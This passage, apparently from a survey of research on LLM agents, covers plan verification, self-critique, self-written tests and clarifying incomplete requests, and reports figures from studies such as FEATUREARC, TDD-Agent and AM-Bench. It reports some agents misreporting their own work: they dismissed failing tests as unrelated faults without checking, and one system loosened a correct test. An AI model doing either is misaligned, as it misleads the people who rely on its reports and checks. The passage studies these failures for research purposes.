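Sometimes the standard plan was the problem. Without a plan, DeepSeek-V3 solved 23 issues that it had failed to solve with the standard plan, DeepSeek-R1 solved 11, Devstral-small 28 and GPT-5 mini 34. In the cases the researchers inspected by hand, the model had followed the plan's instruction to reproduce the bug but had written an incorrect test. It then kept changing the code and failing that test. Without the plan, the model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The researchers add that the model may have seen the solution in training.

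Much of this difference was chance. Across three runs with the same standard plan, the outcome changed on 19% of the 497 issues for GPT-5 mini and on 42% for DeepSeek-R1, with the other two models in between. On the issues where all three runs agreed, there were only 31 extra successes without a plan, down from 96: four for DeepSeek-V3, seven for DeepSeek-R1, 16 for Devstral-small and four for GPT-5 mini. Some of those 31 may also be luck, because the total of 21,120 runs works out to ten per model on each of the 528 issues, which leaves only one run for each setting other than the standard plan.

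### Judging a plan before acting

An agent can also look for flaws in its plan before acting on it. In theory this should be easier than planning, because checking a plan means going through it once, while finding one may mean searching through many possibilities. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, doubted that this applied to language models. They argued that if a model mostly recalls something similar to its training data, there is no particular reason why checking should be easier.

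The study tested GPT-4 on four kinds of problem, with 100 examples of each. In Game of 24, it had to combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. Blocksworld required a plan for rearranging stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld was the same task with the actions and facts renamed to hide their meaning. GPT-4 proposed an answer, judged it in a separate prompt and tried again if it found a fault. In other versions, a program that reliably recognised correct answers judged GPT-4's answers instead. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

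| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 judges its own answers | Program judges and points out the first error | Program judges up to 15 attempts, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

Self-criticism worsened GPT-4's results on three tasks and improved them on Blocksworld. Checking answers with the program improved results on all four, often even when GPT-4 wasn't told what was wrong. Much of the gain therefore came from allowing several attempts and reliably recognising a correct one.

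As a judge, GPT-4 erred on two of the tasks mainly by rejecting correct answers. It rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. It was more useful in ordinary Blocksworld, where it accepted 131 of 155 correct plans and 64 of 345 wrong ones. About 67% of the plans it accepted were correct, compared with 31% of all the plans.

For the two planning tasks, the outside verifier was VAL, a program that replays a plan from the starting state, checking each action's preconditions and whether the final state meets the goal. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a wider framework, LLM-Modulo, built around checks of this kind. A language model suggests plans, and outside critics test them against requirements such as a travel budget. The model tries again until a plan passes every critic that checks a firm requirement. Language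 models may still assess softer matters such as style.

With VAL as the critic, the success rate reached 82% in Blocksworld within 15 rounds and 70% on a set of delivery-planning problems. It reached only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, because a critic can't help much if the model rarely produces a workable plan.

VAL guarantees only that a plan is correct according to the description of the world it is given. In LLM-Modulo, people help build and approve that description for each type of task, and fill in missing details in individual requests. If the description omits the 12 split orders, VAL will accept the plan to refund 48.

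Researchers at Google DeepMind later got much better results from self-criticism. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro check its own plans the way VAL does. Given the rules of the task, the model looked up each action's preconditions in turn, checked that they held and wrote out the resulting state. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, the success rate rose from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when the model judged each plan five times and took a majority vote. With VAL as the judge, it was 91.5%.

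Most of the improvement came from the procedure's rules and detailed instructions. On problems with up to seven blocks, the full procedure raised success from about 56% to almost 80%. When the researchers removed the rules and instructions and simply asked the model to verify the plan by reasoning about it, success reached only 57.5%. Most of the remaining errors in judging plans were false passes, which matter most here because the agent then carries out the flawed plan.

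Those experiments used models from October 2024. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have since become much better planners. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and models from the GPT and Gemini families on newly generated problems, and found that the best of them can produce valid plans with several hundred steps. But VAL checked every plan, so the results don't show how well the models would spot a flawed one.

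*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) warns against relying on a model as the judge unless it is demonstrably better than the planner, since it may be unable to solve the task itself. An agent that reviews its own plan never meets that condition. The DeepMind results suggest the condition is too strict when the rules are explicit, because Gemini rejected many of its own faulty plans. The condition is more relevant when the judge has to infer the rules.

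An outside reference can be wrong too. The same paper found that a Google benchmark listed only one answer for some calendar problems that had several valid ones. Adding planning steps to an agent also doesn't necessarily improve its planning. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) describes 1,800 runs on tasks written in ordinary language, each with a formal description hidden from the agent. Success depended more on the model than on the prompting method or the agent's design.

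### Reviewing plans for household robots

A household task rarely comes with a complete set of rules, so a reviewer has to rely on common sense. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) tests a system that reviews a robot's plan before the robot acts. The system first translates the task into logical formulas. A language model then compares each action with those around it and decides whether to keep, move or remove it, or to add a step it needs. In one example, a plan for making tea heats the water, pours the tea twice and never adds tea. The review removes the second pouring and adds a tea bag.

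Claude reviewed plans written by a very small model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, and reduced ordering errors much more than missing steps. Compared with reference plans, the average number of ordering errors fell from 16.48 to 9.47, unnecessary actions from 9.14 to 8.32, and missing actions only from 10.28 to 10.17. Missing steps may be harder to catch because the reviewer has to think of them, while misplaced steps are visible in the plan.

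The fall in ordering errors may also overstate the improvement. The measure compares a plan with the reference position by position, so one missing action near the start can make every later action count as an error. It also adds an error for each step by which the plan is longer than the reference, so deleting a repeated step can lower the total without improving the order. Not all of the ten missing actions are real flaws, since there is more than one way to do most household tasks.

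*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) reports better results with stronger models. One model marked unnecessary, contradictory or missing actions in 100 household episodes, which contained 1,408 actions, and another revised the sequences. People had produced these sequences by controlling a simulated robot, so the test is weaker evidence about plans that agents write, and it doesn't measure any bias a model has towards its own work.

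| Judge, single review | Share of errors found | Share of flagged actions that were errors |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 85% |
| Fixed rules | 22% | 71% |

Repeated rounds of review and revision raised the best detection rate to 90%. The judges were good at spotting an irrelevant object or an attempt to turn off a microwave that wasn't on. They were worse at connecting steps that were far apart, such as picking up an object and using it much later. They also raised some false alarms. In a table-setting task, a judge marked the second plate as a needless repetition.

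All the judges knew the goal, so they could find faults that a plan-consistency check can't. But the published rates combine unnecessary and missing actions, so they don't show whether these models share the weakness seen in VerifyLLM's results.

### Asking about hazards while planning

A reviewer may find more flaws if it knows what to look for. *PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared successful and failed attempts at the same tasks and identified three common planning errors: not checking every condition in the request, choosing an unsuitable tool and checking sources too superficially. Its agent reviews each plan against this list before acting. If the work goes badly, the agent can make a new plan, which it also reviews.

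They tested the method with GPT-4.1 on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve web searches, documents and several steps of reasoning. The task counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Tasks solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 76 | 46.1% |
| Reflection after acting | 82 | 49.7% |
| PreFlect without the error list | 83 | 50.3% |
| PreFlect without replanning during the work | 85 | 51.5% |
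| Full PreFlect | 96 | 58.2% |

Reviewing plans in advance without the list solved only one more task than reflecting afterwards. The larger gain needed both the list and the ability to replan, so earlier criticism alone doesn't explain it. PreFlect cost about 18% more to run than the original agent.

The reviewer flagged serious faults in 74% of the plans, and about 65% of those faults were failures to check every condition. Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the flagged faults were real, so some may have been false alarms. Still, a plan-consistency check can't find this kind of fault. For example, it would not detect that a plan tests only three of the four conditions in a request.

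Chen and Arifuzzaman provide more direct evidence that planning matters more than a later review. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 data-preparation tasks with hidden problems, such as missing records or mismatched units. In one version, the model simply worked on the task. In the other, it first planned by considering its goals, inputs and possible hazards, then did the task, checked its answer and could try again.

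As Chen and Arifuzzaman report, the share of relevant problems that the model mentioned rose from 0.74 to 0.90. For problems that the prompt had not hinted at, it rose from 0.57 to 0.74. The average task score increased from 0.71 to 0.90, and the researchers traced the sources of the gain:

| Source of the change | Effect on score | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Planning before the work | +0.103 | 57% |
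| Accepting answers with minor formatting faults | +0.087 | 48% |
| Checking the answer and trying again | +0.011 | 6% |
| Tasks that got worse | −0.019 | −10% |

Almost half of the gain came from handling formatting rather than from better reasoning. Haiku sometimes wrapped an acceptable answer in an extra layer of formatting, which the original system rejected and the new one could read. But planning still contributed about nine times as much as checking and retrying. The later check was also fairly weak, because it only read the submitted answer and tested its format. A check that ran new tests on the data might have done better.

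When planning, the refund agent could similarly ask what might cause a late order to be missing from the data. An agent with the knowledge that firms sometimes split orders into several parcels might then look for split orders. This depends on the agent having that knowledge and using it. The same procedure did not help two weaker models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini. Even with Haiku, the plan sometimes identified a requirement that the agent then failed to follow, and the final check missed the error.

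## Misread goals and tests written from the same reading

An agent that misreads a request carries the mistake into its plan, its work and any test it writes afterwards. For example, the refund agent that takes "late" to mean more than five days after ordering refunds all 90 orders on its list. If it then writes a test, the test will probably search for orders that took more than five days and have no refund. There are none, so the test passes even though the agent used the wrong definition of "late".

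In the notation used earlier, a misread goal is a difference between Q, the orders that the request covers, and G, the orders that the agent thinks it covers. The agent's test passes if R, the orders refunded, matches T, the orders that should have refunds according to the test. If the agent works out T from its own reading, then T = G, and a pass shows only that R = G. Comparing R, T and the planned list L can't reveal a misread goal if the agent derived all three from G. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a correlated, or common-mode, failure, meaning that two things produced from the same interpretation go wrong on the same inputs.

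Researchers have mostly studied this problem in coding agents, through the tests agents write for themselves rather than checks against a plan. Both reflect the agent's reading of the request, but a test runs the finished code and compares the results with expected values, which the agent need not take from its plan. A test can therefore catch a flawed plan, for instance if the test includes an order that the firm split into several parcels. It can also leave out something that the plan includes.

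### One reading in the plan, the program and the tests

In *Passing Tests, Missing Semantics*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 written descriptions of 30 data-analysis tasks, based on a standard set of business database queries. For each task, the same model wrote a plan, a program and tests for the program. The researchers then compared the program's output with a reference output that the model never saw.

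They tried three methods. In the first, the model wrote the plan, program and tests once. In the second, it could revise the program when its tests failed. In the third, it first listed the requirements in the request and looked for each one in all three, which it could then revise.

| Method | Programs that passed the model's own tests | Outputs that matched the reference |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
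| Revision after failed tests | 29 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Revision after an audit of requirements | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Strict marking partly explains the zeros. With the third method, the main fault was a column name in 15 tasks and numerical precision in three, neither of which the request had specified. In 11 other tasks, the main fault concerned something the model could have worked out from the request. Even when the researchers ignored column names, number formats and row order, 27 of the 30 outputs were wrong. They could not reproduce two of the reference outputs, but leaving out those tasks did not change the pattern.

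In one task, the program used the price of a single unit where it needed the price multiplied by the quantity, and all ten tests passed. When the researchers repeated the task, the model again used a wrong price formula, and its test data gave the same relative result under the wrong formula as under the right one. Suppose, for example, that a test customer buys two units at $10 one year and two at $20 the next. Spending and unit price both double, so the test passes with either formula. If the customer bought six units in the second year, spending would rise sixfold while the unit price still only doubled, and the test would expose the error.

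Liu, Yang and colleagues also examined 52 requirements that programs from the third method had broken while passing every test. No test covered 24 of them. The other 28 had tests that passed anyway:

- 13 tests covered only part of the requirement
- 11 took the program's own output format as correct
- three used data that could not distinguish right from wrong
- one repeated the program's incorrect logic

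Of the 24 untested requirements, 17 appeared in the plan, so a careful comparison of the program with its plan might have caught them. The other seven were missing from the plan too, and neither that comparison nor the self-written tests would have caught those. The researchers treat this breakdown as exploratory because they did not keep their separate initial labels and so cannot measure how closely they agreed. They also used only one model.

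### Passing self-tests and hidden tests

A larger study shows that a passing self-test can mean little. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FEATUREARC*, gave ten coding agents 73 tasks drawn from the histories of real software projects. Each task builds one feature in two to ten stages, for a total of 263 stages. In one task, the agent first adds a command that starts a job, then a command that also waits for the job to finish, and then support for files as input.

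At each stage, the agent received a description of the required behaviour and a list of the names, inputs and error messages that its code had to use. It could run any tests it liked, possibly including some of the project's own. When it finished, the researchers ran hidden tests but did not tell the agent the result. The next stage started from the agent's code, including any errors.

The agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked as a whole. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 83.6% and 49.3%.

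The last test that the agent ran passed in 73.8% of stages. Only 52.7% of those stages then passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. When the agent's last test failed, 45.2% of stages still passed the hidden tests. Harder stages might produce more failures of both kinds, so the researchers also compared agents working on the same stage of the same task. In that comparison, 52.9% passed the hidden tests after a passing self-test and 47.9% after a failing one.

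The figures look much worse after a stage the agent has already got wrong. The agent still ended the next stage with a passing self-test in 713 such cases, but only 24.5% of those stages passed the hidden tests. However, the self-test was hardly more informative in better conditions, as this table of hidden-test pass rates shows. The 71.3% is calculated from the published share of false passes.

| Previous stage | All stages (%) | Stages with a passing self-test (%) |
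|---|---|---|
| Any, including first stages | 50.4 | 52.7 |
| Passed | 70.2 | 71.3 |
| Failed | 22.6 | 24.5 |

In every row, a passing self-test goes with an increase of only one or two points. The rate is low after a failed stage mostly because the agent is building on faulty code and does worse work. Wang and colleagues found that errors from earlier stages contributed to 72.9% of failures in later ones.

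In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier mistake. Agents noticed the mistake in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so detection was a bigger obstacle than repair. Three language models labeled the stages, and a researcher who checked 60 of them without seeing the models' answers agreed on 56.

Agents also tended to dismiss failing tests. In 321 of the 367 stages they ended with a failing test, they attributed the failure to something unrelated or to a fault that was there before they started. They could have checked this by running the same test on the original code, but did so in only 23 cases. Some of these explanations may have been right, since many stages with failing self-tests passed the hidden tests.

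### Tests that cover every requirement and still miss the error

One possible explanation is that the agents tested too little. When their tests exercised every acceptance criterion, 54.9% of stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 42.1% when the tests exercised only some criteria. Whether the tests covered every criterion predicted success better than whether the agent passed them. Among agents on the same stage, the gap between full and partial coverage was about 12 points, more than twice the gap between passing and failing self-tests.

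But the hidden tests failed in 239 stages where the agent's tests exercised every criterion and the last test passed. All of these were first stages or followed a stage that had passed, so errors from earlier stages are an unlikely cause. Of the 239 failures, 54.4% were labeled as wrong logic or a misread specification, and 24.3% as a missed case or partial implementation.

The 54.4% combines agents that misunderstood a rule with agents that understood it but coded it wrongly. Wang and colleagues do not separate the two, so the figure does not measure how often agents misread goals. In either case, a test can cover the right rule but specify the wrong result. The refund agent could test "refund late orders" with a parcel that took six days and set a refund as the correct outcome, even though the firm had promised delivery in seven.

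To check whether the agents could have known the required behaviour, one researcher randomly sampled 60 stages of this kind and looked at the first hidden test each had failed. The agent's specifications stated the behaviour outright in 34 stages and implied it in 12. In the other 14, it followed from the project's existing code. A gap in the request therefore can't explain the failures in 46 of the 60 stages.

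An agent that gives a function the wrong name can use the same name in its own tests, so the tests run normally even though the code departs from the request. In 228 stages, the agent's code prevented the hidden tests from compiling. Most of these failures came from mismatches such as missing names or wrong input types, and 44.1% of the missing names appeared in the specification for that stage.

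### Weak tests and wrong tests

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) also found in *TDD-Agent* that a wrong answer usually passes the agent's own tests. Their agent writes tests before any code and can then revise both. They used it with three models to fill in 455 missing functions in Python projects. Most of the functions that failed the project's tests had passed the agent's own final tests.

To find out why, Yu and colleagues ran the agent's tests on the correct code. The correct code passed some test suites, which were valid but too weak to distinguish it from the faulty version. It failed other suites, so those contained a false expectation that the agent's faulty code happened to satisfy. A misread goal would produce this second pattern, but so would a simple mistake in working out the expected result. Both patterns appeared with all three models.

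Weak tests may be a more common problem than tests that share the code's errors. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, analysed 249 runs in which agents submitted incorrect code for engineering simulations. In 28.5% of the runs, the agent's tests shared an error with its code. In 73.1%, the tests covered too little, and in 70.3%, they relied on generic consistency checks. A run could have several of these faults. Language models assigned the labels, and the three initial judges fully agreed on only 104 of the 249 runs, so the percentages are approximate.

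More testing of the same kind does not necessarily help. In *EGSS* (2026), the agent tested its own work in 440 of 500 attempts to fix software problems, but 157 of those 440 attempts still produced a wrong fix. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026), agents that wrote new tests ran them an average of 6.45 times on problems they failed to solve and 4.82 times on problems they solved. Running tests many times is therefore not a sign of success, though this doesn't show that testing did harm, since the failed problems were probably harder.

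### Trying only what the check allows

An agent can also test its tests and make the same mistake there. *VerifierBench* gives agents 222 tasks in which they must write a program that judges other agents' work. Before submitting the program, an agent can try it on sample solutions it has written. The 19 models tested in the same framework produced checks that rejected 79% to 96% of wrong solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of correct ones, so false alarms were the bigger problem.

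The researchers selected 16 faulty checks and looked at how each agent had tested the check it wrote. In eight cases, the agent had tried only solutions that the faulty rule already allowed. The paper calls this confirmatory self-testing.

One of the eight comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to judge repairs to a bug that made some database queries refer to the wrong data. GPT-6 Astra wrote a check that rejected any repair that edited a file named `__init__.py`. The task did not forbid such edits, and one of Django's files with that name contains ordinary code where the bug can properly be fixed.

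For its self-test, the agent wrote a sample repair that edited a different file, `query.py`. At first, technical problems stopped the test from running properly, and the agent fixed them. The check then accepted the sample repair, rejected an incorrect repair and rejected an empty one, exactly as intended. On the hidden cases, it rejected all ten wrong repairs but also all four correct ones, because all four edited an `__init__.py` file. (They were minor variations on one repair, so this amounts to a single error.)

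To find the problem, the agent needed to try a correct repair in one of the files it had banned, but it had no reason to while it believed the ban was part of the task. More sample repairs to `query.py` would not have revealed the problem. More incorrect repairs would not have helped either, because a check can reject an incorrect repair for the wrong reason and still appear to work.

The same model, running in a different framework, wrote a check without the ban. This check accepted all four correct repairs and rejected all ten wrong ones. Both versions had passed self-tests in which every correct repair was in `query.py`, so the results did not show that one version was faulty.

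These errors are false alarms, whereas the refund agent's test gives a false pass. The cause is similar, since in each case the agent chose its test examples using the assumption that needed testing. The researchers picked the 16 checks to explain known failures, so those checks don't show how common the problem is.

### When self-written tests do expose mistakes

Self-written tests can still be useful. In *Coding Triangle*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested four models, all now old, on 200 programming-contest problems. Each model's programs passed its own tests more often than the official ones, but they also failed some of its own tests, so those tests caught some errors.

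The study also helps separate weak tests from wrong ones. When the model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, the pass rate exceeded the official rate by up to 40%. When the model wrote only the inputs and a correct solution supplied the outputs, the excess was at most 5%. This suggests that the models' wrong expected outputs hid more errors than their choice of inputs did, the reverse of the pattern in the engineering simulations. These are maximum differences, and the typical ones may be smaller.

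Writing tests can also improve an agent's work. Yu and colleagues compared their full agent with simpler versions, and the table shows the percentage of functions each version got right.

| Version | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 68.4 | 73.6 | 53.0 |
| Code revised after reflection, no tests | 72.1 | 81.5 | 54.1 |
| Tests written first, then only the code revised | 70.1 | 79.6 | 57.4 |
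| Tests written first, then both revised | 78.2 | 90.8 | 59.3 |

The full version did best with every model. Keeping the tests fixed from the start gave smaller gains, and for two of the models it worked less well than reflecting on the code without tests. Some of the first tests were wrong, and an agent that can't change a wrong test may damage good code to satisfy it. This complicates the case for stopping agents from editing their checks, because editing allowed this agent to repair faulty tests, even though it also allowed Lee's system to loosen a correct one.

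A self-written test is most likely to expose a misread goal if the agent derives it from the request and not from its plan or finished work. Before writing the test, the refund agent could reread the manager's message to work out what "late" is measured against. It might then add a case in which a parcel promised within seven days arrives on the sixth, with no refund due. The run with 90 refunds would fail that test.

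Suppose an agent misreads one request in five. If it copies its expected results from its plan, work based on a misreading always passes its tests. If it rereads the request to write the tests, and the second reading is independent of the first, it misreads both times in only 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2). In another 16%, a correct test contradicts work based on a misreading. But in a further 16%, the first reading is right and the second is wrong, so the test fails correct work. The agent therefore can't tell from a disagreement alone which reading is wrong.

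Two readings of a request by the same model are not fully independent, and they can become less so if the agent looks at its own code before writing the tests. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that tests written after the code often reinforced the code's assumptions and overlooked its defects. To avoid this problem, *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), a study of programs for industrial controllers, had a model write the tests first, then write the code in a separate context where it couldn't see them. The model also had to quote or cite the requirement behind each test. This makes it easy to spot a test with no link to the request, but the system did not check whether the requirement justified the test's expected result, and the paper acknowledges that the model could misunderstand the request in the same way in both contexts.

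Comparing tests with separately written code can filter out some misreadings. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) examined 100 faulty tests written by language models. Of these, 28 required behaviour that nobody had requested, and 15 came from misunderstanding the function's description. If a model writes the code separately and follows the description closely, a test with an invented requirement will probably fail on that code. But false alarms, where tests reject correct code, remain a serious problem. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), test suites that models wrote from the specification alone accepted the correct code in only 30% to 56% of cases.

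Rereading the request helps only if its wording settles the question. *On the risk of coding before testing* found the problem especially serious for ambiguous tasks, where the code and the tests may share the same wrong interpretation. If the firm had never promised delivery dates, the refund agent could reread the manager's message and find nothing to contradict its five-day rule.

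## Requests that are incomplete, ambiguous or wrong

Rereading a request can correct a misreading, but it can't supply something the person left out or show that the person asked for the wrong thing. Both are specification errors, which take four forms. In the examples below, someone wants an agent to book a train to Manchester.

| Problem | Request | What the agent could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | "Book me a train to Manchester." | There is no date. |
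| Ambiguity | "Book me a train for next Friday," written on a Wednesday | The trip could be in two days or in nine. |
| Contradiction | "Book a single ticket that covers my journey home too." | A single ticket doesn't cover both journeys. |
| Clear but wrong | "Book the 9:15 on Friday 12 June," when the meeting is on Thursday | Nothing |

The wording of an incomplete or ambiguous request fits several interpretations of what the request covers, while the wording of a request that contradicts itself fits none. An agent can notice either problem without knowing what the person wants.

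In the last row, exactly one version of Q fits, and it isn't W. The agent's reading, plan, tests and log can all match the request and each other, and the person will still arrive a day late. Comparing these documents can't reveal the mistake, because the request is the agent's only evidence of what the person wants. To catch it, the agent would need other evidence, such as the person's calendar. The manager who wrote "late" but meant only the firm's own delays made the same kind of mistake.

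Missing information can be almost as hard to notice. A booking request with no date is obviously incomplete, but one that omits the employer's ban on first-class tickets looks complete.

### What agents do with an incomplete request

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 fully described computer tasks and wrote six weaker versions of each. Three versions were each vague about one element, either the goal, the context or the constraints, and the other three each left one out. Context means information such as which data source to use, and constraints are limits on what the agent may do.

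In a file-counting task, for example, the full version asked for a line count. The version with a blurred goal asked for a suitable summary, and the version with no goal named the file without saying what to produce. In a scheduling task, the version with a missing constraint left out a ban on accessing certain data.

Five models attempted every version three times in each of four agent frameworks, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the original task and obeyed all of that task's rules, including any that the weaker version had left out. The table gives percentages of runs.

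| Version | Finished the task | Obeyed the rules | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers to questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full description | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal blurred | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 (+6.6) |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 (+24.1) |
| Context blurred | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 (+6.6) |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 (+9.6) |
| Constraint blurred | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 (+3.1) |
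| Constraint missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 (+3.2) |

The last column is an estimate because nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. For each run, let J be 1 if it succeeded and 0 if not, and let C be 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if not. F is the average success of the same model and framework on the full description of the same task. The estimated result is:

J′ = (1 − C)J + CF

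If the agent asks a question during a run, the run gets the agent's expected score with the full description. Otherwise, it keeps its own score. This generously assumes that one question is enough to recover everything missing from the request.

Leaving out the goal reduced completion the most. Some agents sensibly paused to ask what to produce and got no reply, which is why the estimated gain is so large. But estimated success is still less than half the rate with the full description, because many agents didn't ask. When the context was unclear, agents used about 60% more tokens than with a full description, perhaps because they searched through possible sources.

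When a constraint was missing from the request, agents finished slightly more tasks than they did with the full description, but they broke a rule in every run they finished. Much of this was unavoidable, since nobody had told the agents about the rule. But a plan based on the same request would probably lack the rule too, so checking the work against that plan would miss the violation. This is an inference from Huang and colleagues' results, as they did not test such a check.

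Agents also seldom asked about missing constraints. No run with missing constraints succeeded, so the estimated gain of 3.2 points equals the average of CF. If F averaged about 76.5% in the runs where agents asked questions, they asked in only about 4% of runs.

How often agents asked depended heavily on the framework. Across the six weaker versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with a framework called NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. Success on clear requests also poorly predicted success on unclear ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with full descriptions, but came fourth and fifth out of five on the weaker versions.

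### Asking before starting work

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents ask for clarification. Its 100 tasks are based on software jobs that each paid at least $4,000 on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The agent receives an incomplete request and is told to clear up the important details before writing any code. A second model plays the client, who knows all the requirements but answers only what the agent asks, and a third model reviews each reply. The agent decides when to stop asking, then writes the software without further contact.

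A task counts as passed only if the software passes every hidden test. A copy of the agent also answers questions about what the client wants, so the researchers can measure the agent's understanding without giving it hints for the code.

Two of the nine models also attempted the tasks under other conditions. The table shows how many of the 100 tasks each model passed.

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
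|---|---|---|
| No questions | 6 | 5 |
| Questions while coding | 26 | 13 |
| Questions before coding | 49 | 39 |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75 | 71 |

Asking questions first helped a lot, but Luna still closed only 62% of the gap between its results with no questions and its results with complete requirements, and Flash closed 52%. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67 tasks when it asked first.

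The agents could ask the client as many questions as they wanted, but they left many useful ones unasked. When they stopped, the client had fully explained an average of only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. The agents could infer some of the remaining details from their files.

Agents produced worse results when they could ask questions while coding than when they had to ask everything first. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents may have confused earlier assumptions with the client's later answers, though they did not test this explanation directly. Clients in the original Upwork conversations also tended to reveal missing requirements early. On average, 69% of those raised after the initial request came up in the first quarter of the conversation.

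Agents sometimes produced the wrong software even after the client gave a complete answer. When the client had fully explained a requirement, the agents still described it wrongly 3% to 6% of the time. They also wrote faulty code for requirements they had described correctly. In one task, Luna wrote that an invalid history should cause an error, while a valid but empty one should return no results. Its code turned an invalid empty input into a valid empty list, so no error appeared. A test based on Luna's own explanation could have caught this.

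The simulated client makes these tasks easier than many real jobs, because it is always available and has precise requirements. Questions are also less likely to help when a request is clear but wrong, because neither side sees a reason to discuss it. The traveller might notice the wrong date if asked "What time is your meeting on Friday?", but probably not if asked "Would you like a window seat?"

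### When more questions stop helping

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which questions are worth asking. They removed information from real bug reports and had one model ask questions before another tried to fix the bug. A simulated user could answer only from the original report. As the number of questions rose, the success rate levelled off and the user could answer a smaller share of them. This is only a correlation, and the model may have asked more questions when the reports were vaguer.

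The researchers then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask for useful information that the user was likely to have. They compared it with two larger models on 250 reports.

| Model asking the questions | Average number of questions | Bugs fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6 |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8 |
| None, with the full report | 0 | 41.6 |

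CLARITI asked the user 41% fewer questions than GPT-5 (about three instead of five), and the number of bugs fixed differed by only three.

People reporting a bug can usually share an error message or their software version, but they are less likely to know the order in which the software's internal parts run. Only about 37% of the questions from GPT-5 and CLARITI asked for information that was missing from the shortened report but present in the original. So on average, about three of GPT-5's five questions asked for information the user didn't have or had already given. Real users may know more or less than their original reports contain.

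Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that unanswerable questions also harm the later work by filling the coding agent's context with useless material. When they trained CLARITI without the reward for answerable questions, it asked 2.5 questions on average and the success rate was 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, so the drop in success rate may also have other causes.

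Sometimes it's best not to ask the user anything. For one bug in a plotting library, GPT-5 nano asked only for information that was already in the bug report, GPT-5 asked only for information the user couldn't provide, and CLARITI asked no questions.

The number of exchanges matters too, since each one makes the user stop and reply. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) removed goals or technical details from programming problems, or replaced precise terms with vague ones, and measured how many turns each agent needed to recover a missing detail. The average ranged from 1.49 turns for GPT-5-Coder to 2.40 for Qwen2.5-Coder. This measure covers only the details the agent recovered, so an agent could score well by asking one good question and missing everything else. The benchmark therefore also measures how many of the missing details each agent found.

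### Finding missing information without asking

An agent should not ask for information it can find itself. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents written requirements from eight open-source projects and asked them to write tests. The agents could see some project files, but not the code that implemented the requirements or the developers' tests for them. The study is about tests, but an agent that writes a plan faces the same gaps in information.

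The researchers ran each test on the correct code and on versions with deliberate faults. With the combination of model and framework that had the highest pass rate, the agent's test accepted the correct code in 82.8% of cases. That share fell to 33.8% when the test also had to catch every fault that the developers' test caught.

To find out why some tests accepted the correct code but missed some of the faults, the researchers examined 200 of them. In most cases, the requirement did not fully state the starting conditions or the expected result. For 120 tests, the missing information was in the agent's workspace, for example in the project's sample files. For most of the other 80, it appeared only in tests that the researchers had removed.

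In one case, a requirement referred to a document with a certain kind of text style. The developers' test loaded a sample document from the project, but the agent's test built the style from scratch. The agent's test caught only 10 of the 110 faults that the developers' test caught.

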